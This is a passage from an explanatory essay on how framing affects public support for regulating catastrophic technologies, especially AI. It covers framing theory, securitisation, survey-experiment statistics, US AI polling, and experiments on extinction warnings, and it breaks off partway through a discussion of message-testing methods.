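# How the framing of catastrophic technology risks affects support for regulation

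## What is a framing effect, and how is it measured?

Framing is the choice of which features of an issue to emphasize when describing it. Advocates of regulation, for example, can present artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear weapons or climate change as a threat to human survival, a matter of national security, a moral wrong, or the cause of one political party. Since the early 1980s, psychologists and political scientists have tested whether such choices change what people think, mostly by showing different texts to different people and comparing their answers. Campaigners can use the results to choose their words. The results also help people interpret polls, because the same public can appear to support or oppose a law depending on how the question describes it.

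A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some of its features prominent and so suggests how to judge it. A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by presenting the same issue differently. *Framing* (Entman, 1993), the source of much of this vocabulary, lists four possible functions of a frame: defining a problem, identifying its cause, making a moral judgment and recommending a remedy. For example, the "cold war" frame in American news presented certain civil wars as problems, communist rebels as their cause, the rebels' aggression as wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy. A frame need not do all four things, and what it leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman observed that before the war over Kuwait, American news offered two remedies, immediate war or sanctions probably followed by war, and rarely mentioned negotiation.

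Entman uses "salience" to mean prominence in a text. In research on public opinion, the word usually means how important people think an issue is compared with others. A voter may favour licences for AI companies but never choose a candidate on that basis. The issue then has low salience for that voter in this second sense, even if the last article about it was vivid.

### Equivalence and emphasis

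Some frames differ only in how they word the same fact. In the best-known experiment, which Entman takes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Programme A would save 200 people for certain. Programme B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose A. A second version kept the outcomes the same but said that 400 people would die under A, and only 22% chose it.

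Researchers call this equivalence (or equivalency) framing, and they disagree about why it works. One account rests on loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Another, which Sahn, Stoker and Lerman discuss alongside it in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, is that the speaker's choice of words conveys information. Sports commentators talk about a baseball team's wins when it is doing well and its losses when it is doing badly. On this account, a listener who hears "20% of water systems are unsafe" may reasonably infer that 20% is worse than usual, though the inference can be false.

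Most political framing instead uses emphasis frames, which highlight different features of an issue and so carry different facts or arguments. Entman cites American surveys about AIDS in which a majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Emphasis frames seem to work by changing how much weight people give to considerations they already have in mind. *A Simple Intervention to Reduce Framing Effects* (Baumer, Polletta and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally in which some people read about free speech and others about public order. The texts changed how important readers judged each concern to be in deciding whether the rally should go ahead. They did not change how quickly readers recognised words such as "liberty" or "danger",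 so neither idea had come more easily to mind.

Sahn and colleagues cite a count in which only about 10% of 372 political framing experiments published since 2000 used equivalent wordings. The frames in debates about dangerous technology are almost all emphasis frames. "AI could end humanity" and "AI could help criminals commit fraud" are different claims, so a reader who becomes more favourable to regulation after the first may have learned something or met a better argument. Emphasis effects are therefore harder to interpret than the effects of equivalent wordings, and they do not by themselves prove that the public is easily manipulated.

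### Securitisation, moralisation and party cues

Security studies has a theory of one powerful frame, the threat to survival. In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde defined securitisation as presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics, and getting an audience to accept this. The theory has four main parts: a speaker, a thing under threat (the "referent object"), an audience and an exceptional measure. Suppose a president (the speaker) tells the legislature (the audience) that a rival state's AI programme endangers the nation (the referent object), and asks for power to seize data centres without a court order (the exceptional measure). If the legislature refuses, the president has made a "securitising move", but securitisation has failed.

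Audience acceptance is thus part of the definition, but it is also the weakest part of the theory. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, point out that the founding texts never settle how an observer would recognise acceptance, or which audience counts. In their example, the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, Prime Minister Tony Blair won Parliament's formal agreement but not the public's moral support. The role of exceptional measures is also disputed. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, notes the objection that leaders in liberal democracies who declare a threat may handle it with ordinary policies. Stritzel (2007) thought scholars had only just begun to turn the idea into a comprehensive theory.

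The Iraq case illustrates a limit of opinion surveys. A survey can show whether members of the public accept that something threatens their survival, but not whether a government will obtain emergency powers, because that depends on a different audience.

Moralisation is the process by which people come to base an attitude on right and wrong rather than on costs and benefits. If nuclear power became cheaper, someone who opposed it because of its price would have a reason to reconsider, but someone who thought it wrong to leave radioactive waste to later generations would not. A text full of moral language is a moral frame, which may or may not moralise a reader's attitude, so researchers have to measure moralisation separately.

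A party cue is information about which party or politician supports a policy, which people can use as a shortcut to form an opinion even if they know nothing else about the policy. *Framing Effects* summarises a survey experiment conducted during a Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters responded to both frames and party cues by holding more firmly to the party they already favoured, whichever way the text argued. This effect was strongest among voters with little political knowledge who sided with the party that "owned" the issue.

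### One sentence in four versions

This invented sentence argues for regulation: "Advanced AI systems could cause serious accidents, so companies should need a licence to build them." Each version below keeps the policy but changes the argument for it.

| Language | Rewritten sentence | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | Advanced AI systems could kill everyone on Earth, so companies should need a licence to build them. | The size of the harm |
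| Security | Advanced AI systems could help hostile states attack our country, so companies should need a licence to build them. | Who is threatened |
| Moral | Companies have no right to gamble with other people's safety, so they should need a licence to build advanced AI systems. | The kind of reason |
| Partisan | Democrats say that advanced AI systems could cause serious accidents, so companies should need a licence to build them. | Who is speaking |

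The existential version refers to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of human prospects. It makes the harm larger and unavoidably changes who suffers it. Scholars call it macrosecuritisation when a speaker presents humanity as a whole as the thing to protect and an audience agrees. The security version narrows the victims to one nation and adds an enemy. So if readers of the existential sentence favour licences more than readers of the security sentence do, the reason might be the death toll, the absence of a foreign enemy, or the appeal to all people rather than one country. To find out which, a researcher would have to write further versions that change one element at a time. Few real slogans differ in only one element, and experiments that use realistic texts deliberately give up some of this precision.

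The partisan version makes the same argument about accidents as the original and adds only the speaker's identity. This cue raises a separate difficulty because its effects on the two parties can cancel out. If it raises support by 6 points among Democrats and lowers it by 6 points among an equal number of Republicans, the average effect is zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the cue did nothing.

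### How a survey experiment works

An ordinary poll can show that people who worry about AI also tend to favour regulating it, but not that the worry causes the support, because worriers may differ from everyone else in age, party, news habits or trust in government. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit a sample, randomly assign each person a text to read, and then ask everyone the same questions. If the sample is large enough, the groups will be about the same in age, party, trust and other traits, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the texts. The average difference between those who saw a text and those who did not is the treatment effect.

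The comparison group in a framing experiment might read nothing, a neutral text, or a rival frame, and the choice affects what the result means. Sahn and colleagues ran their experiment in January 2020 on 3,510 American adults. In the part about social problems, some people read that 20% of Americans live too far from a hospital for adequate emergency care, and others read that 80% live close enough. The other topics in that part were school completion, drinking water and plastic debris in fish. No group read a neutral version, so the experiment shows that the two wordings had different effects, but not whether the bad-news wording raised concern or the good-news wording lowered it.

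Random assignment makes the comparison fair within the sample, but whether the result holds for a whole country depends on who is in the sample. Sahn and colleagues used a panel recruited to represent the United States. Baumer and colleagues recruited 303 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, at $0.65 each. The people they analysed included 179 liberals and only 69 conservatives. Such a sample can test whether a mechanism exists, which was their purpose, but it is a poor guide to how many Americans a slogan would persuade.

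Researchers can measure several things after the text, and much confusion comes from treating them as one:

- Perceived risk: how likely or how serious the respondent thinks the harm is, often with questions about worry or anger.
- Policy support: whether the respondent approves of a particular rule, ideally with its cost stated.
- Salience: where the respondent ranks the issue among others, or how much priority government should give it.
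- Willingness to compromise: whether the respondent would accept a weaker bill, or a politician who agreed to one.
- Action: whether the respondent signs, gives, writes or votes.

Action is the hardest outcome to observe in a survey, so many studies measure stated intentions instead. People who answer that they "definitely would" volunteer may not go on to do so.

### How large a sample has to be

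Suppose 1,000 people read a neutral text about AI and 70% of them support a licensing law, while another 1,000 read a warning and 74% support it. Some of this 4-percentage-point difference could be due to chance, since two groups of 1,000 would rarely support the law at exactly the same rate even if they had read the same text.

The standard error measures how much luck to expect. For two percentages it is the square root of the sum of each group's variance divided by its size:

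√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 1,000) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 3.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 7.9 points. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Zero lies just outside this interval, so the result is statistically significant by the usual convention. But the data fit a trivial effect nearly as well as they fit one of almost 8 points, and a newspaper reporting that "warnings raise support by 4 points" would overstate the study's precision. If the true effect is 4 points, a study of this size would produce a significant result only about half the time.

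If 300 people in each group are Republicans, and their support also rises from 70% to 74%, the standard error grows to about 3.7 points and the interval widens to roughly −3 to 11. The same 4-point difference is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The study therefore can't show whether the warning works with Republicans, because the data are consistent with both no effect and a 10-point increase.

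Small subgroups also produce exaggerated findings. With 300 people per group, a difference has to reach about 7 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 4 points, every significant result in the expected direction will be far too large, and researchers find those results easiest to publish.

Comparing two parties is harder still, because the difference between them includes the sampling error in both estimates. With 300 Republicans and 300 Democrats in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the two parties' treatment effects is about 10 points. Reducing it to 4 points would take nearly 2,000 people from each party in each group, close to 8,000 in all. Many claims that a message "works on conservatives" come from much smaller studies.

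Baumer and colleagues found that, among conservatives who saw the ordinary version of their survey, 42.9% believed in "global warming" and 63.2% in "climate change", a gap of about 20 points. But the 69 conservatives were spread over four groups. If the split was even, each group had about 17 people, and the 95% interval around the gap would run from about −13 to 53 points. The main test, which used the full seven-point scale and compared conservatives with liberals, was still significant, though narrowly (p = .04). The finding is credible mainly because the percentages were close to those in earlier work, including a nationally representative sample. On its own, the study would be weak evidence about how many conservatives change their answer.

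### Why concern can rise without policy support

A person may become more frightened of AI and still doubt that a licence would help, distrust the agency that would issue it, or think it would cost too much. Another may already have fully supported licences, for the sake of jobs or privacy, so their support cannot increase.

The second possibility leads to a ceiling effect, in which support has little room to rise because nearly everyone already agrees. Suppose a message wins over one in four of the people who do not yet support a law. If support starts at 70%, the message adds 7.5 points. If it starts at 94%, the message adds only 1.5 points, which is too small a change for an experiment with 1,000 people per group to distinguish from zero. A null result on a very popular policy is therefore weak evidence that the message is unpersuasive. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking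 how strongly people agree, stating a price for the policy, or making respondents choose between the policy and something else they want.

Sahn and colleagues measured both concern and policy support. On scales from 1 to 7, the bad-news wording raised anger by 0.67 points compared with the good-news wording, judgments of seriousness by 0.48 and worry by 0.47. It raised the priority that people thought government should give the problem by only 0.28, and for most issues taken separately it had no clear effect on priority. Average priority was 4.29 among those who read the good-news wording, close to the middle of the scale, so ratings had room to rise and a ceiling effect cannot explain the smaller increase.

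Other respondents in the same survey read the problem statement followed by a proposal to improve matters, with an estimated cost of $10 billion a year in the hospital example. One version described everything in terms of bad outcomes, the other in terms of good ones. The two groups were almost identical in their approval of the policy and their willingness to support a petition or volunteer. Different people answered the questions about problems and the questions about policies, so the experiment did not measure how a person's anger affected their own opinion of a policy. The policy half also had only 412 to 450 respondents per issue, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, respondents given the bad-outcomes version had read the same alarming sentence that made others angrier. Sahn and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar result. Students who read how many black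 and white college athletes failed to graduate judged the racial gap more serious than students who read how many graduated, but both groups held the same opinions about remedies.

Framing can sometimes change opinion on policy. Sahn and colleagues tested equivalent wordings, whereas most political frames bring in new considerations. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 political framing experiments of various kinds. They found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects on attitudes and emotions were small in more realistic studies where people met competing frames.

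## How far does support for AI regulation depend on the wording of the question?

Most Americans already favour regulating AI, but the size of the majority depends on what pollsters ask. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 97% of American adults agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Only 54% thought the US government should write those rules for private companies, and 53% thought companies should work out rules together. Framing could therefore raise support for government rules much more than support for rules in general, which is already almost universal.

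Support stays high when pollsters mention a trade-off. In the Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults in September 2026, 81% put safety before innovation, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Neither poll tied the trade-off to a particular law. Vigers and Lall note that Gallup did not explore which rules people had in mind.

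Other questions produce smaller majorities. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. In that survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, while about eight in ten thought the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published the same week in October 2026, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. According to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026), 57% of registered voters thought the Trump administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress.

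These polls differ in their samples and dates as well as their questions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of wording. Comparisons within one survey are better. In August 2025, for example, 68% of Americans supported government regulation of AI when the stated purpose was to ensure public safety and 61% when it was to ensure economic stability, a difference of 7 points (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025).

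### Eleven questions to the same voters

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents a much larger comparison, from an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute advocates regulation, and in its press release *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), about an earlier poll, it said voters "want lawmakers to act". But it published the full wording of its June questions in *AI Toplines* (2026), so readers can check how balanced they were. The first eight rows below are the institute's own comparison of support for federal oversight across question wordings. The last three are statements about keeping AI under control, which it reported separately.

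| Format | What respondents considered | For | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of two approaches | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| | A government focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| | Formal review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| | Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| | Standards led by government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |
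| Support or oppose, with arguments on both sides | A bill requiring companies to test models before release | 71% | 13% |
| | A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| | National security testing by government experts | 59% | 23% |
| Agree or disagree, with no opposing argument | A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 86% | 6% |
| | Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI | 84% | 7% |
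| | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they can control it | 82% | 8% |

Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across the eight questions, and opposition never exceeded 24%. This is good evidence that majority support does not depend on one favorably worded question. It is weaker evidence about the effect of wording, because the questions describe different policies. The institute mentions "split-sample experiments", in which random parts of the sample see different versions of a question, but apparently every respondent answered all eight of these questions, so this was not such an experiment. The toplines give subsample sizes for other questions that only some respondents answered, but none for these eight. The margin of error for the full sample was 4.2 points, so even if the institute had tested two wordings on random halves, a difference in support of less than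 about 8 points could have been due to chance.

Consider the lowest and highest figures among the support-or-oppose questions. Both mentioned the same main objections, government influence over companies and slower innovation, yet one policy got 59% and the other 71%. In the 59% version, government experts test models in cooperation with companies. In the 71% version, the law obliges companies to run the tests. Voters may have liked the legal duty, or they may have disliked the government testers. Gallup's survey counts a little against the second explanation, since 48% of its respondents wanted the government to test AI systems and only 37% wanted each company to do it. (Independent experts did best, at 72%.)

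The 78% figure comes from a lopsided question. The description of mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control. The description of "no regulation" mentioned only that companies would have no new duties and that users would be responsible for illegal acts, with nothing about innovation or cost. The institute's report says that most policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection, but this one did not. One of the report's chart headings also overstates Republican support. It says that "every oversight measure tested" exceeded 65% among Republicans, but the toplines show 61% to 64% on four of the eight questions.

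### How the alternative changes the answer

Support in the survey shifted most when the institute changed the alternative respondents were offered. The institute asked voters to choose between mandatory standards, no regulation and a temporary ban, two at a time. The ban would make it illegal to build AI systems more powerful than today's until further research had proved them safe. Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, standards to the ban by 66% to 21%, and the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

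Support for a ban was therefore 63% or 21% among the same voters, depending on the question, even though both questions described the ban in almost identical terms. A question about local data centres showed a similar but smaller shift. 57% of voters would have banned new data centres from their community when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% when the alternative was one whose AI systems had to meet safety and other requirements.

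These voters may be answering consistently. Someone who ranks mandatory standards first, a ban second and no regulation last would choose a ban over no regulation but standards over a ban, and all three results fit a majority with that ranking. A campaigner who quotes only the 63% leaves out that most of those voters would switch to mandatory standards if they were proposed, while an opponent who quotes only the 21% leaves out that most voters prefer a ban to no regulation.

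### Why agree/disagree questions inflate support

Some respondents agree with almost any statement, out of politeness or haste, or because they have no view. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias. If 10% of people agree with anything, and the other 90% divide 70 to 30 in favour of licences for AI companies, then 73% will agree that "AI companies should need a licence" (10 + 0.9 × 70), but 37% will agree that "AI companies should be free to operate without a licence" (10 + 0.9 × 30). The two figures add up to 110% because 10% of people agree with both statements. A pollster can detect acquiescence bias by giving one statement to a random half of the sample and the reversed statement to the other half. The AI Policy Institute did not use reversed statements, so nobody can calculate how much acquiescence added to its figures of 82%, 84% and 86%.

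Agree/disagree questions also tend to give only one side. None of the institute's three statements mentioned an objection or a drawback. The statement about Congress was easy to agree with because it combined two claims, that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, and because "addressed" could mean anything from a committee hearing to a ban.

Inflation explains at most part of the gap between these answers and the 59% to 71% in the support-or-oppose questions, because an off switch is a milder demand than a federal review process. The third statement and the ban are easier to compare. Of the same voters, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. A law against more powerful systems until research proves them safe is similar but stricter, and it got 63% when the alternative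 was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. The 82% therefore probably overstates support for a moratorium.

### Safety or innovation, government or companies, national or international

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) dealt with several of these problems in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* by using a conjoint experiment, in which people compare proposals whose features vary at random. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, respondents read a short, balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in that area. A proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, was written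 by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because the researchers varied these three features separately, they could estimate how much each one mattered.

The proposal's aim mattered most. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, about 56% against 44%. They also preferred government to firms and international to national rules, but only by about 3 points each. The preference for safety was slightly stronger than the 12-point gap suggests, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the time. That is a clear preference, but much less lopsided than Gallup's 80% to 9%. Perhaps the most important of the many differences between the two questions is that "innovation" in the experiment was a goal of regulation,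 whereas the fast option in the Gallup survey meant reducing the rules.

Preferences differed between countries, which the averages do not show. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, modest in India, and not statistically significant in China (p = .07). Only respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government to firms, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international rules.

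The experiment also shows that forced choices have their own biases. Respondents chose whichever proposal came first 55.8% of the time. This did not distort the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions, but it could distort an ordinary poll with a fixed order. The preference for government over firms was also 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third topics a person considered than in the first. Since the overall gap was only about 3 points, respondents may have had hardly any preference at the start. Still, Lundgren and Tallberg trusted choices more than ratings. Chinese respondents rated all the proposals higher than people elsewhere did, which the researchers thought was probably a difference in how people use rating scales.

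Americans also agree less when a pollster offers several possible regulators. When Fox News gave voters a list, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress, while only about one in ten wanted no regulation. In an October 2026 Harvard/Harris poll, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026). Yet when another pollster that month asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, only 33% included a new federal agency. Trust may explain part of this. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 American survey and found that people who trusted the government more also supported slowing AI development and banning some systems more strongly.

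### Broad support, low salience

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. But only 21% put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. The share choosing AI was up from 7% in December 2025 and 11% in August 2026.

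A stricter question, which asks voters to name their top two issues, gives a lower figure for AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which just 6% named AI. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 25% of all voters thought so but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI highly, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected it. They were hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a top issue. Convincing more people of the danger might therefore do little to make AI a higher priority for voters, though only an experiment could settle that.

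Because support is broad, a legislator who votes for safety standards is unlikely to anger many constituents. But salience is low, so few constituents will punish a legislator who delays or weakens the bill, and party leaders and companies have more influence over the outcome. In June 2026, respondents to an AI Policy Institute survey preferred required safety review to voluntary review by nearly three to one. In September, President Trump announced an agreement with AI companies on voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments, in place of new federal rules. Low salience made that choice less risky, though it is not the only possible reason for it.

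Legislators can't count on AI remaining a low priority for voters. Jain compares AI with abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until after the ruling.

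## Does warning that AI could end humanity raise support for regulating it?

Reading about catastrophic risks from AI probably makes people somewhat more willing to regulate it. The evidence is thin, because the largest experiments on extinction warnings reported how the warnings affected beliefs about AI's dangers but not how they affected support for policy. Some critics of the warnings think talk of extinction is so gripping that it distracts people from harms AI already causes. Others, including people who want strict rules for AI, think it fails to engage the public.

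### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that warnings about a future catastrophe make people care less about present problems such as biased algorithms, deepfake pornography and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short opening text. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

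Study 1 began on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1 asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems, a measure the researchers called capability. They then realised that this question might mix likelihood with impact, so Study 2 asked separately how likely each problem was to happen within ten years and how significant it would be. Study 3 asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

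The table shows the effect of the existential headlines, in points on each rating scale.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
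| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The adjusted P value corrects for this and is safer to rely on.

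The headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Ratings of immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly, except in Study 2, where readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That result just missed significance after the correction.

That drop is the best evidence for distraction in the data, but Study 3 did not replicate it. Study 3's estimate was small and positive, and the 95% interval calculated from its P value is about −0.2 to 0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the one in Study 2. The Study 2 results also fit the distraction hypothesis badly, since the same headlines seemed to make immediate harms look more likely. However, Study 3 differed from Study 2 in having no British participants and in asking each person to rate every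 statement instead of one chosen at random.

Participants in Study 3 rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms, and Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about the immediate ones. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* fairly objects that the ratings only show which risks people think are more probable. Participants also rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about the same, which is odd because hardly anyone can believe that human extinction would matter no more than biased software. Perhaps a scale that stops at 10 is too limited to show the difference.

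The experiments test the distraction hypothesis only as it applies to individual opinion. Participants could rate one risk higher without rating any other lower, whereas a legislature has limited time for AI bills. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom the same essay quotes, distinguishes distraction in people's opinions from distraction among the advocacy coalitions that influence policy. Narayanan says he was wrong about the distraction argument. He also doubts the coalition version, because the "safety" and "ethics" camps have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. By contrast, Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accuses AI companies of flooding the debate with future risks as a defence against regulation. Experiments with headlines could not settle whether that accusation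 is true. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes claimed only that talk of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in Study 1 whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign it, and asked participants in Study 2 about their support for AI governance and policies. The published article does not include results for these questions.

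### Experiments that asked about regulation

The most direct test is in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. In her experiment, 1,200 Americans read one of three articles or none. Every article explained that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. One focused only on the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. Roniger then asked participants whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

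Support was significantly higher among readers of each article than in the control group. It was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. The fearful article raised perceived risk and support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

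Roniger tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and therefore asks readers to treat the results with caution. The experiment also used only one article for each tone, so something else in the writing could explain a difference between them. A bigger problem for campaigners is that the control group read nothing, so the experiment can't show whether an article about catastrophe raises support for regulation more than one about fraud or lost jobs.

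An experiment published in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025 suggests that an article about more ordinary harms also raises support for regulation. Researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks, including serious errors, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. Another read a matching article about AI's benefits, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition. The article about risks raised participants' ratings of the importance of federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale (p = .008). It lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, about three times as much. The article about benefits raised support for development by 0.24 points but did not reduce support for regulation.

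The 0.21 difference may partly reflect how the researchers screened participants. They removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but control participants had no article to read, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they read. Comparing the readers of the two articles with each other would avoid this problem.

Very short warnings seem to do little. Brewer, Wilson and colleagues showed some participants a single sentence describing AI as dangerous, disruptive and possibly the end of humanity. Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who didn't see the sentence. In a pilot study by Wilson, by contrast, 80% of participants said they had become more supportive of federal regulation after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. But they were reporting their own change of mind, and could easily guess which answer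 was expected.

An hour-long event on the subject moved opinion further, among people who were already worried. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys.

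Before the event, these 89 people estimated on average a 50.5% probability that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Afterwards, their average estimate was 56.9%. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

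The survey did not ask about regulation. The closest question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before anyone had spoken, 93% agreed, so the rise to 96% is weak evidence of an effect, though the share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73% to 85%. The audience was also unusual, because its members had chosen to spend an evening at a talk with that title. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% did.

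The study also had no control group, and the speaker was one of the two researchers. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the average change among those who stayed is too high. The results show that a sympathetic audience can become more worried in an hour, but not how long the worry lasts or which laws it would lead people to support.

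### Why extinction came last in a test of messages

Some evidence supports campaigners who advise against leading with extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk. They share the aim of preventing catastrophe with campaigners who lead with extinction, but disagree with them about how to achieve it.

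The researchers used best-worst scaling, also known as MaxDiff. Respondents saw four of the 18 messages at a time, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. Those two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons between the four messages, leaving unknown only the order of the two they didn't pick. Each person answered 15 such questions, seeing each message three or four times on average. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times.

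The simplest score is the number of times people chose a message as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 3,500 times and was chosen as best 900 times and as worst 500 times would score about +0.11. One that appeared equally often but had 500 best and 1,200 worst choices would score −0.20. Forcing a choice has an advantage over asking people to rate each message, because many people rate every message as convincing.

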